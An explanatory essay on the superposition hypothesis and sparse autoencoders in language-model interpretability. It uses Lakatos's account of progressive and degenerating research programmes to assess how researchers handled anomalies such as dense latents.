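# How the superposition research programme handled observations that did not fit it

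## What the superposition hypothesis says and what it assumes

According to the superposition hypothesis, an artificial neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has numbers to hold them, by giving each property its own direction in space and letting the directions overlap. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to explain what a trained network does by analysing its internal states. Earlier papers in the field had speculated about superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked it out in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition* and gave what they believed to be the first unambiguous demonstration, in very small networks. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Since 2023 researchers have applied the idea to real language models, mainly with a tool called the sparse autoencoder.

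### Neurons, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector, and the length of this list is the layer's dimension. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of a small model where each activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Each of the 512 numbers is the output of one neuron, which adds up its inputs using learned weights and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Here that function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

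Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one thing, but only some do. Bricken and colleagues report a neuron in their model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they originally proposed superposition to explain them.

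A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The superposition hypothesis assumes that each feature is represented as a direction in activation space, and that the further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Early evidence for meaningful directions came from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Each neuron's axis is only one of infinitely many directions in the space. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, and some neurons help represent several.

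Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that start on one neuron each and are then rotated together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original arrangement. The paper therefore adopts a definition that does not refer to neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

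Bricken and colleagues found a second way to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. They trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which leaves no room for overlapping directions, and the neurons were still polysemantic. An example with one neuron and four features, A to D, shows why. The features never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. Polysemantic neurons, which first suggested the hypothesis, thus have at least two other explanations, so the evidence for superposition has to come from what the directions do.

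### Why rare features can share space

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a layer with a few hundred dimensions has room for far more of them than it has dimensions. Storing features along these directions causes interference. A later part of the network reads a feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends along that feature's direction, and if another active feature has an overlapping direction, the measurement includes some of the other feature too.

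Sparsity limits this interference. Elhage and colleagues give the examples that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and most are not in a clause about music. If only a handful of a layer's features are active on any one token, only those can interfere, and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can filter out much of the small false signal that results. A closely related result from compressed sensing is that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter one if nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero.

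### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a network so small that they could write its features themselves. The input x is a list of n made-up feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, so that h = Wx plays the part of the activation vector and the column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. The same matrix, transposed, then reads the features back:

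x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of the directions of features i and j. On the diagonal it gives the squared length of a feature's direction; off the diagonal it gives the interference between two features. The vector b holds one bias per feature, a constant that shifts the readout up or down. Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

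L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a stand-in for how much that feature would help a real network at its task.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. Its loss is roughly the sum of a term that falls when the network represents another feature and a term, Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² over all pairs, that rises whenever two directions overlap. The increase from overlap always outweighs the decrease from representing another feature. With the ReLU, negative overlap adds no loss when only one feature is active. The readout of a feature that overlaps negatively with the active one is below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. A negative bias can also push the readouts from small positive overlaps below zero.

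Given five features of differing importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data represented only two of the features. A network trained with each feature absent 80% of the time represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### A pentagon worked through

Suppose five features have directions of length 1 at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the ReLU, each feature's readout is the cosine of its angle to feature 1, which gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two negative readouts to 0, but feature 1's two neighbours each keep a false readout of 0.31.

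Rearranging the directions cannot eliminate the overlap. Shi and colleagues give a general lower bound: for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs of distinct directions, come to at least d(d − m)/m, which is 7.5 for five directions in a plane. The pentagon meets this bound exactly. It suits the toy model because most of the total comes from negative overlaps, and the ReLU can set the resulting interference to zero.

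A bias can remove the remaining leak. If we subtract 0.45 from every readout and lengthen the directions until their squared length is 1.45, the neighbours read 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 and feature 1 reads 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. Smaller values of feature 1 are read too low. A value of 0.5 gives a readout of 0.28, and a value below 0.31 gives 0. Averaged over all values from 0 to 1, the change still halves the squared error on inputs with one active feature. Elhage and colleagues found something similar in their trained pentagons, which had a slight negative bias and adjusted lengths.

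Two active features are another matter. The table gives the readouts for features 1 to 5 in order.

| Active features | Plain pentagon | With bias and longer directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at value 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, at value 0.5 | 0.5, 0.15, 0, 0, 0.15 | 0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at 1 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3, both at 1 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

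When two neighbouring features are active together, the readout overstates both. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the readout, with the bias in place, shows both as absent and feature 2 as present, though the reverse is true. No decoder could correct this, because the sum of directions 1 and 3 is 0.62 times direction 2, so the activation vector is the same as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.62.

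How well superposition works therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, as in the setting where Elhage and colleagues obtained a regular pentagon, two or more are active together on 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this rises to 81%.

Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, with two on-or-off features in a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. If each is active with probability p, a ReLU decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 95% at p = 0.05 and nothing at p = 0.5. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are, so the scheme depends on the nonlinearity. Using a bound from compressed sensing, Elhage and colleagues argue that at a fixed level of sparsity the number of features their toy model can recover grows only in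 proportion to the dimension, by a factor that rises as the features become rarer. A network of this kind therefore cannot use all of the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions available.

Elhage and colleagues admitted in 2022 that it was unclear how much of this carried over to a language model. They thought superposition itself would probably generalise, but were much less sure about the pentagons and the other tidy shapes, some of which seemed to them "too elegant to be true".

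### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

In a language model, researchers can record activation vectors but not the list of feature values x or the directions that produced them. If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector a is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and it may be possible to work out that list from enough activation vectors. This is an old problem, known as sparse coding or dictionary learning, and Elhage and colleagues listed it as one way of dealing with superposition. Another was to train networks without superposition, which Bricken and colleagues tried and abandoned after the experiments with one active neuron.

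They turned instead to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a large stock of directions. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activation vector into a longer list f:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b) + c)

Wₑ is a learned matrix, and b and c are learned biases. Each entry of f is the value of one latent, as researchers call the units of an SAE. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

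a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i. Apart from the bias, this is the toy model's equation h = Wx, with latents in place of features.

Training minimises the squared length of the reconstruction error, the part of a that the sum fails to rebuild, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latent values. The penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, because an active latent lowers this total only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, setting the others to zero. The average number of latents active on a token is called L0. The researcher chooses the total number of latents, called the dictionary size, before training. Bricken and colleagues tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512-dimensional layer, training on 8 billion activation vectors.

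Bricken and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) over more powerful methods of dictionary learning, partly because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot read. Solving the compressed-sensing problem exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, so the model is certainly not doing it. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers.

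In the SAE they studied most closely, which has 4,096 latents, one latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. Only one neuron had Arabic script in any of the twenty examples that activated it most strongly, and it had just one such example. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The SAE isn't trained on the model's predictions, so this is evidence that the latent tracks something the model uses. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a closely matching latent.

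### Seven assumptions

Getting from the pentagon to that Arabic latent takes a good many assumptions, and they do not all have the same origin.

1. Features combine by addition. When several are active, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Elhage and colleagues state this outright, as part of their definition of a linear representation.

2. There are more features than dimensions. This is the hypothesis itself, and they state it too. Their argument is that large language models know about people of very modest fame, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons.

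3. Features are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues list this among the assumptions behind their artificial data, though what they claim about the world is only that *many* features seem to be sparse. Most of their experiments give every feature the same sparsity. They did vary it in a few, and there the toy model gives a more frequent feature more room.

4. Each feature is one direction. This also stands in the 2022 definition, where every feature fᵢ has its direction Wᵢ. Elhage and colleagues had thought of features that spread over several dimensions, and referred readers to an appendix on them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) Chris Olah, one of the 2022 authors, conceded that they had never published the appendix, and that their definition had run together two different claims, one-dimensionality and addition.

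5. Where a direction lies matters only through interference. Nobody asserted this in 2022, but it is built into the toy model. The loss depends on W only through WᵀW, so rotating all the directions together changes nothing, and what a feature means does not enter the loss at all. Two features end up near each other or far apart because of their importance and how often they occur, separately and together (correlated features come out at right angles or, when space is short, side by side).

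6. There is one definite list of features. In the toy model there is, because the researchers wrote it. For real networks Elhage and colleagues left the matter open. They considered three definitions of a feature and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. They clearly hoped for a list, since they wanted to enumerate all of a network's features in order to show that it would never do certain harmful things, but they counted not knowing how many features to look for among the obstacles. Bricken and colleagues wrote of a "basic set" of meaningful directions, and yet declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

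7. A good enough SAE recovers that list. This came in with SAE practice; in 2022 sparse coding was only a proposal. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the goal explicit. Their 2023 preprint posits unknown "ground truth network features" and asks for a dictionary in which every one of them has a matching direction.

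The last assumption is the most open to doubt. Shi and colleagues point out that it can be possible to read feature values from an activation vector but impossible to determine the directions behind them, so accurate reconstruction does not establish that an SAE has found the right features. They also cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, though trained SAEs may still be useful.

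In the toy model researchers can check each assumption separately, and Elhage and colleagues could fairly call superposition the "ground truth" there. In a language model they mostly have to look through an SAE, so every observation also depends on the assumption about recovery. Suppose an SAE contains a latent that is active on half of all tokens. The network may have a feature that is not rare. Or its features may all be rare, and the SAE may have learned a latent that matches none of them because a frequently active latent was an easy way to reduce its error. To tell which is true, a researcher needs to test a prediction that follows from only one of these explanations.

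## How Lakatos tells a progressing research programme from a degenerating one

When a prediction rests on several assumptions, its failure does not show which of them is false. Astronomers and chemists faced this difficulty long before anyone trained an SAE. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of science at the London School of Economics, asked which responses to such a failure are reasonable. He gave his best-known answer in the essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes", in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). Roughly, he argued that scientists may protect a theory from almost any awkward result, as long as the changes they make to protect it lead them to new facts.

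### Why a failed prediction refutes only a bundle

Lakatos was arguing with his older colleague Karl Popper. For Popper, a scientific theory has to forbid some possible observation, and scientists have to drop the theory if they make that observation. Lakatos objected that the most admired theories forbid nothing on their own. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not fix where any planet will be tonight. An astronomer also needs the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies involved, and has to assume that nothing else affects them. If A₁ to Aₖ are all these assumptions and O is the prediction, the reasoning is:

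- If A₁, A₂, … and Aₖ are all true, then O.
- O is false.
- So at least one of A₁, …, Aₖ is false.

Seven assumptions have 2⁷ = 128 combinations of true and false, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all seven are true. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics at the start of the twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. Philosophers call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

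Lakatos invented a story about a physicist, working before Einstein, who finds that a small planet strays from the path he has calculated. The physicist keeps Newton's laws and suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Astronomers spend three years building a bigger telescope and find nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. No observation forces him to give up Newton's laws. Lakatos did not think the physicist was cheating, because each guess gave someone a reason to look for something nobody had expected.

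Observations depend on assumptions too. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms consist of hydrogen atoms, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The measured weight of chlorine was about 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. But this measurement counts against Prout only if the chlorine is a single pure element, and chemists considered a sample pure once it had gone through the accepted chemical procedures. In the twentieth century, scientists found that chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with weights close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one, which gives an average of about 35.5. Ordinary chemical purification does not separate them.

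Lakatos concluded that when theory and observation clash, the conflict is between two theories, the one under test and the "interpretative" theory that turns readings into facts. He advised replacing the first, then the second, then perhaps both, and keeping whichever combination adds most to what scientists have successfully predicted. For superposition in language models, the interpretative theory is assumption 7, that a good enough SAE recovers the network's features. An odd latent may be evidence against superposition, or the SAE may have failed to separate the network's features, as Stas's chemical purification failed to separate the isotopes of chlorine.

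### The hard core and the protective belt

A research programme, in Lakatos's sense, is a series of theories that share some central claims, which he calls the hard core, while the rest changes. Under a rule called the negative heuristic, the programme's members do not blame the hard core when a prediction fails. They blame one of the auxiliary assumptions, which form a "protective belt" around the core, and change it.

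In Newton's programme the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The belt included the list of known planets and the theory of how the atmosphere bends light. In 1694 Newton visited John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, told him that some of his data contradicted the new theory of the Moon, and explained how to correct them. Newton also taught Flamsteed a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed revised his data accordingly.

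A programme also needs a positive heuristic, a set of hints about what to work on next. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. This contradicted his own third law, by which the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both move round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets and gave them size, spin, mutual attraction and eventually bulges. He made most of these changes because the theory required them, before any observation prompted them, and he must have known that the early models were false. Elhage and colleagues' toy model, with its made-up features, somewhat resembles these early models.

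### Uranus and Mercury

In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers could not calculate an orbit that matched the observed motion of Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. Each calculated where such a planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory searched where Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune within one degree of that position.

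Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, was moving round the Sun faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. Later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit were causing it. A French country doctor claimed to have watched a planet cross the face of the Sun, and Le Verrier believed him. Astronomers looked for the planet, named Vulcan, for decades, especially during eclipses, but never confirmed a sighting.

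In November 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit by changing the hard core. General relativity, which replaced Newton's law of gravitation, gives an extra movement of the perihelion on every orbit:

Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e is the orbit's eccentricity, which measures how far it is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds per century.

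Le Verrier proposed Neptune and Vulcan by the same kind of argument, and each time he told astronomers where to look. Nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which proposal was good, but when astronomers looked, they found Neptune and did not find Vulcan.

### Progress, degeneration and "ad hoc"

Lakatos calls a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory keeps the successes of the one before and also predicts some new fact. The series is empirically progressive if some of these predictions come true. A programme is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. Each revision has to predict something new, but occasional confirmation is enough.

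For Lakatos, a new fact had to be improbable, or even impossible, in the light of what people already knew. Someone who sees one white swan and concludes that all swans are white has made no progress in his sense, because the conclusion predicts only more white swans. The same standard applies to superposition research. If researchers revise an assumption to allow for an odd latent in one language model and then find similar latents in a second model, they have learned that the oddity is common, but they have not confirmed a new prediction unless the revision also predicts where such latents should be absent or what else should come with them.

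Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a revision can be ad hoc.

One way a revision can be ad hoc is that the revised theory predicts nothing new. Lakatos's example is Galileo's claim that bodies on Earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing beyond what the theories he hoped to improve on already ruled out. Redefining a term so that an awkward case no longer counts as an exception is often ad hoc in this way.

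In the second, the theory makes new predictions, but none of them come true. Lakatos cites the theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed in 1924. The predicted planet Vulcan is another example.

The third covers revisions that pass both tests but do not grow out of the programme's positive heuristic. A physicist could add to Newton's laws an unrelated guess about the boiling point of some liquid. If the guess came true, the enlarged theory would have made a new and successful prediction, but nobody would say that the theory of gravitation had improved. Philosophers call this the tacking paradox. To deal with it, Lakatos required that a revision connect with the rest of the programme by more than the word "and". He admitted that this brought back a little of the appeal to simplicity he had criticised in Duhem, and people can still disagree about what counts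 as connected.

### What counts as a new fact

Astronomers had known about the unexplained shift in Mercury's perihelion for more than half a century when Einstein explained it, so by Lakatos's first definition it was not a new fact and did not count in favour of general relativity. The theory still got credit for predicting that light bends near the Sun, which astronomers confirmed during the eclipse of 1919, but most physicists thought that Mercury counted too.

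Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed an amendment, which Lakatos accepted in a paper they wrote together on Copernicus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the amended view is that a fact is novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and it was either unknown or not something the programme's hard core had been devised to explain. On this view Mercury's orbit counts as novel, because Einstein had designed general relativity to solve other problems.

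Einstein may have had Mercury in mind when he built general relativity. In 1907 he wrote to a friend that he hoped to explain the planet's orbit, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso used an earlier version of the theory to calculate the effect and got 18 arcseconds. If the test is what a scientist had in mind, Mercury is a doubtful case, and historians would have to settle questions about evidence by reading letters. John Worrall, who had studied under Lakatos, put the emphasis on how scientists construct a theory. For him, a known fact supports a theory if they did not use that fact to build it, above all to fix a quantity that the theory had left open. Einstein's formula easily meets this condition because it contains only the mass of the Sun, the speed of light and the measurements of the orbit, none of which he could have adjusted to get 43 arcseconds. Le Verrier had to choose Vulcan's mass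 and distance to produce the excess he had measured, so the excess was no evidence for Vulcan.

Worrall's version is the most useful for superposition. Several groups may notice an effect within months of one another, so it can be hard to establish who knew what when. It is usually easier to see whether a revision contains an adjustable part that researchers set to match the observation. Suppose someone responds to latents that are nearly always active by allowing a certain number of frequent features, and chooses that number by counting those latents. The revised theory then gets no credit for the count. It could get credit for correctly predicting what those features do, if nothing about what they do went into the revision.

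### When to give up

Lakatos wrote that there is "no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". The better theory has to explain what the old one got right and predict things that the old one made unlikely or ruled out, and some of those predictions have to be confirmed. Anomalies alone are never enough, since in Lakatos's view every theory has some from the start. So general relativity falsified Newton's theory of gravitation, but the failure to find Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, did not.

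It isn't clear how strictly Lakatos meant this as a rule. He thought Marxism had degenerated because its bold early predictions had failed and its defenders explained each failure only afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have allowed that people could reasonably abandon it even without a better theory of capitalism. If so, people can reasonably stop working on a programme that has no successor, though only a successor can supersede it. Whether superposition has a rival that meets his conditions is a separate question from whether its revisions have been progressive.

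Lakatos's friend Paul Feyerabend, also a philosopher of science, raised a harder objection. Lakatos conceded that degenerating programmes sometimes recover. If scientists must leave a degenerating programme and funders must stop paying for it, they will sometimes abandon one that was about to recover, which is much the same fault that Lakatos had found in Popper. If scientists may stay as long as they like, the standard rules out nothing and is hard to tell from Feyerabend's own slogan, "anything goes". A time limit would avoid the dilemma, but Lakatos gave none, and any particular number of years would be arbitrary.

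Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice. A philosopher can say how a programme is doing at present without telling anyone to leave it. Scientists may stay with a degenerating programme, provided they admit that it is degenerating. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that may call people criminals but never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer to the dilemma in Lakatos's letters to Feyerabend, and treats it as an open problem.

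The method has also produced an embarrassing verdict. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with the one that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next, far too quick for heredity to explain. Verdicts of this kind are therefore provisional, especially for a programme as young as superposition, but they can still be well or badly supported at the time. An honest appraisal of how things stand is worth having even if it doesn't tell a researcher what to do next, and the reply to Feyerabend seems good enough for that purpose.

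### Four questions

For superposition, Lakatos's account comes down to four questions about each observation that did not fit.

1. **What did researchers expect beforehand?** The best evidence is something they published before the observation. Failing that, the expectation has to follow from assumptions they had already stated.
2. **Which assumption did they revise?** The answer may be the assumption about SAEs, as it was the assumption about purification in the case of chlorine.
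3. **What did the revision newly predict?** The observation that prompted the revision does not count, and neither do further examples of the same thing.
4. **Did anyone confirm the new prediction?** "Not yet" is a different answer from "no", because a prediction that nobody has tested may still succeed.

All four questions have clear answers for Neptune, and Vulcan fails only the last. Cases from interpretability are rarely so clear. The first question is often the hardest to answer, because "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) hedged many of its expectations about real networks.

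### A narrow and a wide hard core

Unlike Newton's programme, the superposition programme has no agreed hard core. This fits Lakatos's view that a hard core takes shape slowly, by trial and error. A narrow hard core would contain only the first two of the seven assumptions, that features combine by addition and that there are more features than dimensions, while a wide one would contain all seven.

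Each has some support. The first two assumptions contain the hypothesis, and Olah's distinction between addition and one-dimensionality lets a researcher keep addition and give up one-dimensionality. But the hope of listing all of a network's features, which made superposition exciting, depends on assumptions 6 and 7.

The choice changes the verdict in every case where researchers revise one of assumptions 3 to 7.

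| What happens | Verdict with the narrow core | Verdict with the wide core |
|---|---|---|
| The revision makes a new prediction, and tests confirm it | The programme progresses | A better programme replaces the original |
| The revision predicts nothing new, or its predictions fail | The programme degenerates | Researchers have left the original programme and have nothing better |

A hard core that includes too many claims is too easy to refute. If Newtonians had counted "Uranus is the outermost planet" as part of their hard core, the discovery of Neptune would have ended their programme, but it was one of the programme's greatest successes.

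The narrow core has the opposite problem, as the pentagon from the toy model shows. Its five directions point to all sides of a plane, so every point in the plane is a sum of one or two neighbouring directions with non-negative weights. Assumptions 1 and 2 alone therefore fit any scatter of activation vectors. Under assumption 3, if each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, then 77% of the vectors are zero, 20% lie along one of the five directions, and only 2.3% can lie anywhere else. Finding the vectors spread evenly over the plane would refute this combination of assumptions.

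The core makes no predictions on its own, but that isn't a defect, since Newton's laws alone don't predict the night sky either. It does mean that superposition has to be judged by its protective belt. The narrow core may not be independent of the other assumptions. Saying that there are more features than dimensions requires counting features, and it is not obvious how to do that without assumption 6, that there is one definite list of them.

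Researchers also cannot escape a bad verdict by moving from the wide core to the narrow one after the evidence has come in. Someone who accepted all seven assumptions in 2023 and now defends only two has a theory that rules out less than before. Lakatos thought that merely reducing a theory's content resolves a contradiction only in words. The retreat would count as progress only if it came with a new prediction.

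## Latents that are active on a large share of tokens

Under assumption 3, features are rarely active. If that is right and an SAE recovers the features, its latents should rarely be active either. Most are, but by 2024 researchers had also found latents in language-model SAEs that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. They call these latents dense, usually with 10% as the cutoff.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, inspected the densest latents in a range of SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 768-dimensional activation vectors. The SAEs differed in size and training, but the same few latents kept turning up:

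- One grows stronger later in the text and is active on about 40% of tokens.
- One grows stronger towards the start of the text (about 35%).
- One marks the first token (about 30%). It has a value close to 14.7 there and much smaller, apparently meaningless values elsewhere.
- One responds most strongly to repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess notation (about 20%).

Among the ten densest latents Gao and colleagues also often found two whose directions were almost exactly opposite.

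### Explanations that blame the SAE

An SAE that is allowed many active latents per token can become dense throughout, whatever the network's features are like. Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, taken in order and at right angles to one another. An SAE with k active latents per token could assign one latent to each of the first k principal components and keep them all active on every token. This reconstructs the activation vectors badly when k is small, but becomes competitive as k approaches the layer's dimension. Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions by measuring the average density of the 768 densest latents. Dense solutions began to appear at around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512, where the latents were noticeably harder to interpret and a larger dictionary reduced the error much less than at smaller k. With 2,048 latents and k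 = 512, the average latent has to be active on a quarter of all tokens, so density at this setting is no evidence about the network.

This doesn't explain the few latents that recurred across SAEs. Gao and colleagues thought the opposite pairs were probably a symptom of "optimization failure", meaning that training had stopped short of the best solution. In their view, the less dense latent of a pair cancels out false activations of the denser one.

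A team at Google DeepMind tried to get rid of dense latents altogether. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a collection of research notes, one of which, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, is by Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Callum McDougall and Lewis Smith. A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero whenever its value falls below a learned threshold, and its usual training penalty is proportional to L0. L0 is the sum of the latents' frequencies, so one latent active on half of all tokens costs exactly as much as 500 latents active on 0.1% each. The three researchers added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. If pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i is active, the new penalty is proportional to

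Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term catches up with the first. With p₀ at 10%, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens costs only 1% more than before, while one active on half of them costs six times as much.

Researchers trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, using a penalty that removed most dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. These SAEs tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs on interpretability when each latent's score was weighted by its frequency, though another design scored best at low L0.

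They were unsure whether this was an improvement. They had not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks, and they thought that some dense latents might be meaningful directions that nobody had yet interpreted. They also suspected that the penalty might merely split a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split lowers the penalty. With p₀ at 10%, a latent active on half of all tokens has a penalty of 3.0, but five latents that divide those tokens equally have a total penalty of 1.0.

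A reader objected online that the penalty was ad hoc and that dense latents might be the axes of a subspace the network uses all the time. One of the researchers replied that ad hoc training methods are fine if the evaluation measures what people care about. That is a reasonable defence of the penalty as a tool. If the penalty were used to defend assumption 3, it would be ad hoc in Lakatos's first sense, because it was bound to reduce density and implies nothing new about the network.

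### Retraining without the dense directions

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the network. They worked mostly with Gemma 2 2B. They took an SAE trained on the model's final layer, removed the subspace spanned by the directions of its dense latents from the activation vectors, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third SAE. They ran this comparison with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

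The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still had many. This is evidence against the idea that training produces dense latents regardless of the data. The number of dense latents also stopped changing within the first 100,000 training steps, which makes it less likely that they are a sign of unfinished training.

The experiment shows that something in those directions causes dense latents, but it does not show that the cause is a dense feature. Suppose 1,000 features, each active on 0.1% of tokens and independent of the others, all overlap slightly with one direction. At least one of them is active on 63% of tokens, so the activation vectors have a component along that direction most of the time, even though every feature is rare. Deleting the direction would remove the dense latent in this case too. Sun and colleagues expect that some dense latents are noisy sums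 of rare features, and they describe distinguishing these from dense features as an open problem. They ran the test only on the last layer, which has more dense latents than the middle of the model.

### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Sun and colleagues measured the pairing with an antipodality score. For two latents i and j they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, and latent i's score is the highest product it reaches with any other latent:

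sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of sim(encᵢ, encⱼ) · sim(decᵢ, decⱼ)

Two latents that are opposite in both respects score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers checked and found no duplicates. Most dense latents, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, scored above 0.9. The pattern held in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and in two SAE designs.

The pairs follow from the rule that a latent's value cannot be negative. Suppose the network stores a quantity s, which may be positive or negative, as the vector s·d. A latent with direction d can only add positive multiples of d, so it can represent only half of the line. Two latents can represent all of it:

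max(s, 0)·d + max(−s, 0)·(−d) = s·d

At most one of the two latents is active at a time. If s is positive as often as it is negative, each is active on up to half of the tokens, which fits the upper end of the reported range.

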